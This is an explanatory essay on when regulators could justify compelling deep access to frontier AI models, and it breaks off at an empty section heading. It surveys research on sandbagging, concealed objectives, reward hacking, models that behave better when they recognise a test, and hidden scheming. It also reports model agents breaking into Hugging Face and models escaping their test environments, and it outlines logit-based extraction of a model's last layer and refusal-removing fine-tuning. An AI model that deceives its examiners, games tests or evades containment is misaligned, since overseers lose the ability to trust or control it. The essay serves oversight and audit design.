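# What evidence should justify forcing deep access to a frontier AI model

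## What is deep access to a frontier model, and when is it forced?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and keep most of their workings private. Outsiders who want to know whether a model is dangerous usually have black-box access, meaning they can send it inputs and see only its outputs. Deep access also lets them examine the model's internals, non-public material such as training data and the developer's own test results, or both. Access is compelled when a legal order requires the developer to give it or face a penalty.

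An authority may consider forcing deep access when it suspects a danger that outside testing has not shown. Suppose a regulator has reason to think that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, although the public version refuses every such request. Any proof would be on the developer's servers. The developer may refuse access because it has something to hide, but it may also have legitimate concerns about the risks of close inspection. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warned in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that outside access can jeopardize trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse, and can expose personal data. If the regulator copies the model to check it, that copy could also be stolen.

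How much access an examiner needs depends on the question. In NTIA's example, a researcher who wants to know whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes may need only inputs and outputs. Commenters told the agency that judging what a criminal could do with a stolen model takes much more access, since the examiner has to work with everything the criminal would have.

### What the developer holds

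A language model starts as a network of more or less random numbers, called weights. In training, a program gives the network a passage of text from the training data, has it predict the next word, and measures the error. It then calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce that error. These directions are called gradients. The program repeats this process an enormous number of times, and anyone with a copy of the resulting weights can run the model and alter it. When the trained model processes an input, its layers compute intermediate values, called activations, and the last step produces a score for every possible next word.

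Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, and they add separate filters, called classifiers, to the model they sell. During development, their staff run internal evaluations to test what the model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards work.

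Training data can show what the model had the chance to learn. If a developer claims to have filtered out a dangerous topic but the dataset is full of it, the claim is false, though the model may or may not be able to use the material. Nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous by reading its weights, which are a list of numbers, but someone who has them can, for example, run the model without the developer's filters or record its activations. Activations may contain signs of behavior that is not apparent from its answers, such as deliberately underperforming on a test ("sandbagging").

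With fine-tuning, an examiner can find out whether a refusal hides an ability by training the refusal away and asking again. This gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). But an examiner who fine-tunes a model on hazardous material also has to rule out having taught it the ability being tested.

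Internal evaluations are evidence of what the developer knew and when. Charnock and colleagues point to developers who report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would if someone bypassed them. Full transcripts could show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Outsiders may currently get far less. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

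Some evidence cannot be found in the finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Investigating such an incident requires logs, earlier versions of the model and access to people who were there.

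### What the examiner sees, and where

Types of access differ in what the examiner gets to see. Grey-box access adds limited internal signals to black-box access, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the examiner make full use of the model's internals, including its weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model, whether or not a copy leaves the developer. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, internal evaluations, logs and staff.

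Access also varies by where the work happens. An examiner can send remote queries or use a structured interface, a controlled connection for running approved analyses of the model's internals while the weights stay with the developer. The work can also run in a secure enclave, isolated hardware that performs an agreed computation on secret inputs and releases only the agreed result. In an on-site review, the examiner works at the developer's premises or on the developer's systems. The developer can also give the examiner a copy of the model.

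| Where | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | The usual outside test | Answers plus next-word probabilities | Unavailable through ordinary queries | Unavailable through ordinary queries |
| Structured interface | Queries to unreleased versions | Probabilities and filter scores | Approved analyses of activations; fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Controlled searches of training data |
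| Secure enclave | Secret test questions meet a secret model | The same, with agreed internal signals | An agreed analysis of the weights, with only the result coming out | An agreed search or count over private data |
| On-site review | Tests on the developer's machines | The same, with internal signals | Work on the full internals under supervision | Records, code and interviews with staff |
| Transferred copy | Unlimited queries on the examiner's hardware | All probabilities | Any analysis or alteration | Copies of datasets and documents |

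Neither enclaves nor on-site review is always the more intrusive. An enclave can process the complete weights and the entire training set and release only a yes or no. But because both sides agree on the computation beforehand, reviewers can't use it to follow up on anything unexpected. Reviewers on site can, but only within the terms of their access, which may be narrow.

OpenAI's recent pilots are an example. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside assessors and describes a secure on-site environment for them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months with "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces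 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of.

An embedded evaluator in the full sense is an independent examiner who has access like an employee's for an extended period. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes such evaluators observing models during training and speaking directly to staff, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information they should have. Such an evaluator will learn things that no enclave would release, and may carry them to the next client. Whether an enclave or an embedded evaluator poses the greater risk to a developer depends on what each is allowed to access and remove.

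The terms "grey-box" and "white-box" don't have settled meanings either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean logs, prompts and records of what an AI agent did, without the model's internals, and includes the training data in white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box, along with access to some activations. A legal order would do better to list the items it requires, because a demand for "grey-box access" alone would invite a dispute about what the developer had to provide.

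### Access levels AL1 to AL3

The most detailed attempt at such a list is the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues. They divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They further divide information into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, each of which a developer can disclose to a minimal, substantial or comprehensive degree. They combine these into three levels of access, each including the one before.

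| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including helpful-only versions, versions from during training, the model's written reasoning, and filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
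| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the examiner's data, next-word probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Adds detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, where a release decision hangs on the result |

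Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a customer gets. The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which it does not define. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. AL2's label, "substantial information", slightly overstates what it provides, since its entry for training data is the same as AL1's. No frontier company appeared to have disclosed more. AL3 includes white-box access, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried this on a closed model.

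One kind of access doesn't readily make up for the lack of another. Even an examiner who has the entire dataset can find it very hard to detect a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers) with black-box queries. Similarly, an examiner who has only four days can make little use of a large set of internal reports.

A more basic limit of the taxonomy is that it gives a good vocabulary for what access an authority might demand, but no rule for when the authority may demand it. Charnock and colleagues wrote it for evaluations that outsiders arrange with developers, and they present it as a set of options for companies to choose from according to their priorities. A model's level depends mostly on how capable it is, and not on whether anyone suspects the developer of concealing something. They leave for future work the question of when evaluators need deeper access.

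### What happens when the developer refuses

Access is voluntary if the developer can refuse it without legal consequences. The deepest arrangements so far have been voluntary. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety but can show it to outsiders who then report their conclusions. The next month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so the public knows that this evidence exists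 but can't evaluate it.

Governments ask for voluntary access too. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, reported in June that US officials were urging Meta to share its models for review. That same month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' ability in cyber operations to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

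When access is a condition of release, the developer may refuse it but then cannot release the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes proposed legislation that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. Such a rule gives an authority little power over a model that the company uses only internally, and Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to arise from internal use.

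Developers cannot opt out of compelled access. NTIA cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to compel access to general-purpose AI models.

In practice, voluntary access can be hard to distinguish from forced access. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as "voluntary in form" while pointing to the review system it creates, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, even spoke of a de facto licensing system. A company that hopes for government contracts may not feel free to decline. But the two still differ legally, because a developer who has volunteered can set the scope, redact the findings and call off the visit, and the authority has no order to enforce.

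### Suspicion, trigger and standard of proof

A suspicion is a belief that something is wrong, together with whatever supports it, while a trigger is the fact that entitles someone to access. Suppose a tenant reports a damp patch on the ceiling, and the landlord suspects that a pipe is leaking in the apartment above. If the leases let the landlord enter any apartment after a neighbor reports water, the report is the trigger, whether or not a pipe is leaking. A lease can also provide for an inspection every spring, which is a trigger that requires no suspicion. The capability threshold in the US order is of this second kind, because a model can cross it without anyone thinking that its developer has done wrong.

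The standard of proof is how sure the landlord has to be before acting, and it makes sense for it to rise with the damage the inspection would do. A damp patch is enough to justify knocking and looking under the sink. Tearing up the floor calls for more, perhaps a plumber's reading from a moisture meter. If that reading is wrong and the pipes are dry, it is a false positive, a finding of danger when none is present. A false negative is a missed danger, such as when the plumber checks under the sink and reports no leak while a joint drips beneath the boards.

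Levels of access to an AI model differ in how intrusive the examination is, judged by what the examiner sees and where, much as looking under a sink is less intrusive than lifting the floorboards. A building inspector can use a moisture meter in the apartment below to find signs of a leak before entering the one above. With AI, much of the evidence that would justify opening a model's weights or a developer's records is in those weights and records, so an examiner may be unable to get it beforehand.

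## What can deeper access reveal that outside testing cannot?

An authority must decide whether to demand access before it can look inside a model, so it needs some idea of what it would find there. In early 2024, the case for looking inside rested mainly on argument. Since then, researchers have hidden abilities and aims in models and counted how often examiners with different tools found them. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning than for reading a model's activations, and well-designed queries have sometimes worked better than internal tools for finding hidden aims.

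### The argument of 2024

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly sent queries and read the answers. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) called this claim unsubstantiated and argued against it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

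Their main objection is that queries can reveal failures but can't prove there are none, however many are run. Examiners have to guess which inputs matter, so they tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't provoke, such as backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also can't separate the model from its filters, so an examiner may not know which produced a refusal. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

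Casper and colleagues explain that access to a model's gradients lets an examiner calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a harmful answer. The resulting text often looks like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on an open model and reusing the text on the closed ones.

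If an examiner worries that a model panders to its users' politics, querying the model only lets them compare its answers. Access to the model's activations, its internal state, also lets them train a classifier to tell whether a user has come across to the model as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't adapt to them.

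With deeper access, examiners can fine-tune a model, which can undo its trained refusals. They can also use documents and data to work out where to look and to trace a problem to its cause. Audits of widely used public datasets, for example, have found child abuse material that earlier checks missed.

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques, and much of the evidence that gradients make attacks stronger came from systems that process images. They acknowledged that gradient-based attacks are harder to apply to text and that tools for interpreting activations were imperfect. They had a good argument that deeper access allows more tests, but how much more those tests would find was still largely unknown.

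### Altering the model to see what it can do

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests part of the argument, though not independently, since Casper worked on both papers. It starts from the same coverage problem. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and there are vastly more possible 20-token inputs than particles in the known universe.

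They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and trained it with eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions per method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

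The most successful unlearning method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An examiner limited to queries would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when nearly all of it was still there.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute also supplied a private attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. With so little training, the attacks more likely recovered knowledge the models already had than taught them the subject, although some attacks did use biology papers.

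Tampering attacks were less useful for predicting the results of input attacks. Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under input attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four included tampering attacks. In a smaller experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and input attacks.

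Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious upper estimate of what a model can do. That estimate is the right one for an authority worried about a thief who could alter a stolen model, but it may greatly overstate the danger from customers who can only type prompts. All 65 models came from one small base model, so the exact success rates may not apply to a frontier model.

### Looking for a hidden aim

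When testing for an ability, the examiner knows what to ask for. A hidden aim is harder to find, because the examiner doesn't know what it is or when it will show.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game", in which one group hides something in a model and other groups try to find it. They used documents describing reward hacking to plant it as an objective, so that the model pursued high scores from its training process at the expense of what its users wanted. They then trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), asking the model outright did not work, but sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can label, could recover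 the objective.

The game showed that a blinded team can find a concealed objective, but it provides little evidence of how often teams will. Three of the four teams succeeded. If every team had the same chance of success, that result would be consistent with any chance from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so adding more teams would not have shown how well they do on other models. The game included no model without a concealed objective, so it could not measure how often teams would report one that wasn't there.

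A later game did include innocent models, and the examiners lost. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people examined five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored below their ability on certain tests. The other three were benign but had odd habits that could look suspicious, such as switching languages. The team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, which are simple classifiers used here to look for deception in a model's activations. It judged one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three benign models.

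The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. This time it judged two of the five models correctly, which is still worse than chance. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so the team could not be sure that a model that improved had been sandbagging.

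Fine-tuning can show an authority that a model has a dangerous ability, which may justify stopping a release. It is much weaker evidence that the model concealed the ability, and weaker still that the developer knew. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of examiners, and they caution that models trained to underperform in this way may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag without being trained to.

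AuditBench replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so it could repeat the exercise thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to disclose the behaviors when asked. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

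| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied opening words for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the tools that needed the model's activations did as well as the three best query tools. Altering activations to make the models more honest made the investigations worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was hostile to AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two query tools.

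The successful query tools depend on control over the format of the conversation, which ordinary outside testing through a chat window doesn't give. For instance, an examiner needs a special connection from the developer to write the first words of the model's reply. An authority could demand such a connection without asking to see the model's internals, and AuditBench suggests that it should try this first.

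The agent's weakness may also explain some of the poor results. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, which a better investigator might have followed up, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. On the hardest group of models, though, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

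### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods become less reliable if the model behaves differently during an examination. A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better when it detects a test. A clean black-box result could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the test.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if a model can recognize the test. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and it has a test that flags 90% of deceptive models and no honest ones. A clean result should lower its estimate to about 2%. Now suppose that a deceptive model recognizes the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. The same result should then lower the estimate only to about 12%.

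Frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts. As a practical consequence, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites the case of an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

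To check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, examiners usually read its written reasoning and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Examiners who can edit a model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow, can test whether its awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

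Activations can also reveal awareness that never appears in the model's writing. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model this way, it found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Developers can then suppress the signs of awareness by "steering" the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it saw some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios.

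The effects of steering on safety-relevant behavior vary in size and even direction from model to model, so an examiner can't assume that steering reveals a model's true behavior, or apply a standard correction to a black-box result. Steering does provide a second result to compare with the first. If the model behaves well in both tests, the examiner can have more confidence in the original result, but if it behaves worse under steering, the examiner has a reason to distrust that result.

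Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that a model's awareness of being tested affects every black-box result, and that they should get access to activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect such awareness. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from this access. Most of the internal measurements it relies on also come from the developers, partly because outsiders can't repeat them without the access.

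### How far to trust the internal tools

Even with complete access to a model's internals, examiners can't directly read its intentions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested current tools on a case that should be easy. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used at most four of ten listed attributes. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false one. An AI examiner saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with output from a tool that inspects the model's internals, and had to predict the rest.

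When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other popular methods gave no reliable benefit. They mostly detected which attributes the model was reading and the values of those attributes, not which attributes decided the answer. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle with rules this simple are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

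I'm not sure the tools are quite as weak as that suggests.

 

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that planting the rule had damaged the models' ordinary abilities, such as holding a conversation. When they planted the same rules by a gentler method, one internal tool worked better on the models whose abilities had recovered most. Some of the failures may therefore come from damage to the test models. Test models can also make internal tools look more effective than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training sometimes leaves traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read. An aim that arose by itself during training might not leave such traces.

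Some researchers have responded by lowering their ambitions. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a team's move toward work that it can check on concrete tasks with today's models, and gives Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. This approach seems right for investigations too. Examiners can use steering to check whether a model represents a situation as a test, but not whether it has any bad intentions. An authority that opens a model's internals to answer the second question will probably get an inconclusive report.

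### What only the developer's records can settle

Training data can also reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss, and it is a simpler case than the Hugging Face break-in. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits mostly missed a loyalty planted in a model, while a scan of the training data flagged some of the examples responsible, although their samples were small. The data can also show how much hazardous material got past a developer's filters, which Charnock and colleagues list as a possible disclosure.

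Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a broader case for examining the training process, focusing on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. A fully trained model that schemes escapes detection if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and examiners can't follow its reasoning. But it may have been less careful earlier in training. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and one of these may show a bad tendency that further training later hides.

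Checkpoints show that a tendency appeared, and the training data can help explain why. If a model learned to game its training from one faulty dataset, the developer can probably fix the problem by removing that dataset, but the problem is much harder to fix if hundreds of training tasks each rewarded the behavior a little. Apollo worries that developers will be under pressure to choose the easier explanation, which is a reason to let someone else examine the data.

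A log of the developer's decisions can reveal a problem that neither the checkpoints nor the data make obvious. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they do it every time something alarming appears, they may train the model to look safe without making it safer. To detect this, an outsider would need to know what staff saw at each point and how they responded.

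Apollo acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge on its own, so nobody knows exactly what to look for, and that there is no agreed limit on corrective training. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself.

The case for access to the developer's own test results is stronger, because an examiner can compare them with the developer's public statements. Full transcripts can also help distinguish a model that behaves well from one that has memorized or recognized the test. For safeguards, Charnock and colleagues list error rates, the thresholds that trigger filters, and known vulnerabilities. An examiner might eventually find some of these weaknesses by querying the model, but queries would not show whether the developer already knew about them.

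### The least access for each suspicion

Confirming a suspicion often takes less access than dismissing it. One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but even a thousand refusals don't rule that out. The table therefore treats confirming and dismissing separately, and lists the least access that could plausibly be enough for each, since deeper access also exposes more information to leaks. No row requires a copy of the weights, since a structured interface or an on-site review can provide the access listed.

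| Suspicion | Least access that could confirm it | Least access that could dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can get dangerous help from the public model | Black-box queries | None can rule it out; fine-tuning that fails to produce the ability is strong evidence against it |
| Refusals or "unlearning" hide a dangerous ability | Queries to a helpful-only version, or fine-tuning if that version also fails | Fine-tuning, with enough time to try several methods |
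| The model deliberately underperforms on tests | Fine-tuning to recover the ability, plus activations or training records to show that the model was holding back | No reliable method yet; fine-tuning can at least establish what the model can do |
| The model behaves well only because it recognizes tests | Its written reasoning, with permission to edit it | Activations and steering, and only for the situations tested |
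| The model has a hidden aim or loyalty | Queries with control over the conversation's format | No reliable method yet; training data and activations can reduce the suspicion |
| The developer trained on material it claims to have removed | A controlled search of the training data | The same search, with proof that the dataset is complete |
| A bad tendency appeared in training and later training hid it | Queries to checkpoints | Checkpoints, training data and the log of decisions |
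| The developer knew of a danger and did not report it | Internal test reports and messages | Full test records and interviews with staff |

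## What security risks does each level of access create?

Anything that helps an examiner may also help a rival developer, a criminal or a foreign government. Deeper access isn't always more dangerous. Querying a version of the model that never refuses counts as black-box access, but a criminal would find it more useful than most white-box measurements. The risk also depends heavily on whether the developer can limit the harm after a leak.

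The table covers ordinary access arrangements, such as remote accounts, document rooms and file transfers. It excludes secure enclaves, which have their own flaws.

| What the examiner gets | What could leak | Who would gain most | Can the developer undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Answers that others can train on | Rival developers | It can close the account but can't recall the answers |
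| Next-word probabilities | The model's width and its last layer | Rival developers | No, but the information has limited use |
| Versions without refusals, fine-tuning, filters | Dangerous help and ways around safeguards | Criminals and hostile states | Partly, by cutting off access and repairing the safeguards |
| Documents and staff | Training methods and security plans | Rivals and hostile states | It can change security plans, but nobody can unlearn a method |
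| A copy of the weights | The model itself | Anyone with the hardware to run it | No |

### Imitating a model from its answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model and fine-tunes its own model on the useful answers. This may not take many answers. A Reuters review of Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used machine translation to help turn them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

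In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The companies reached the models through resellers that hid their identities, and they shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

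How much distillation matters is disputed. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025, although these came out in August and September 2025. There is other evidence of illicit distillation, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes it, in one case from a model in Anthropic's strongest classes. Distillation gives a rival only some of a leading model's skills, and the rival still needs a great deal of computing power.

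Customers can already query released models, so an examiner who does the same adds little risk. The risk is greater if the model is unreleased or if the examiner can read its full written reasoning, which distillers put effort into extracting. A few thousand test transcripts that include the reasoning could be a useful training set, so the examiner has to protect the transcripts as carefully as the account used to query the model.

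The agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An examiner who sends thousands of systematic questions may look like a distiller and could unknowingly evaluate altered answers. An order for access should therefore exempt the examiner's accounts from such countermeasures.

Queries can also cause harm even if nobody steals anything. An examiner testing a model's hacking skills has to let it act, and the test environment has to contain it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for containment failures and found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*).

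### What next-word probabilities give away

Grey-box access can reveal part of the model itself. To score the possible next tokens, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, **W**. The table has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** × internal state

The list of scores is much longer than the internal state that produces it. In one of Meta's Llama models, for instance, the internal state has 8,192 numbers (*h*) and the list has 32,000 scores (*l*). If an attacker collects the lists for more than *h* random prompts, the extra lists are therefore combinations of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives *h*, the model's width, which is often a clue to its total size. A standard matrix calculation then recovers **W**, the matrix that turns the internal state into scores, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

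In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to OpenAI's commercial models with the company's permission. The interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but let customers add a "bias" that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token. Because they knew the size of the bias, they could correct for it and work out the original scores. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

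Recovering the last layer cost about $4 for a small model called ada and $12 for another called babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5, finding the width cost $200 and $800, and the team estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. To protect the weights, the team did not extract those layers, but OpenAI confirmed the widths were correct.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can set the bias and see the probabilities in the same query, so one defense is to allow only one of the two per query. An authority could accept the same restriction, because an examiner may need the probabilities to measure a model's performance more precisely but not need to set a bias.

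The harm from such a leak is permanent but small. In the largest Llama model that Carlini and colleagues tested, the last layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to further layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how to use the model's outputs to detect a narrow layer just before the last one. This gives a rival another clue about the model's design, but the rival is still far from having a working copy.

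### Misuse of white-box tools and versions without refusals

Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help an examiner reconstruct parts of a model, possibly even its weights, but the evidence for this is thin for frontier models. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier attacks that recovered whole networks worked on small, simple ones and did not scale to commercial language models. Another attack, which Charnock and colleagues cite on weight theft, assumed that most of the model was already public and recovered only a private last layer.

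The more immediate danger is that someone uses the tools for harm. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who gets a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. A thief with an honest evaluator's password could do the same. The developer can watch for this and close the account if it keeps logs, which the European Commission may have disabled for its own evaluations. But closing the account doesn't stop the attacker from using a working attack the model has already written.

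An examiner's findings can be dangerous too. Testing the filters thoroughly produces a collection of prompts that get past them, and an examiner who fine-tunes away the model's refusals will have a dataset for doing so. If the prompts leak, an attacker could try them on the public model the same day, though the developer can usually retrain the filter in response. The fine-tuning dataset may stay useful for longer, because it could work on any later version that an attacker can fine-tune.

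When an authority has to give public reasons for its decisions, describing a weakness in enough detail to prove the danger may also show readers how to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting hazardous details that aren't central to the result, and sending the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security.

### Documents, staff and know-how

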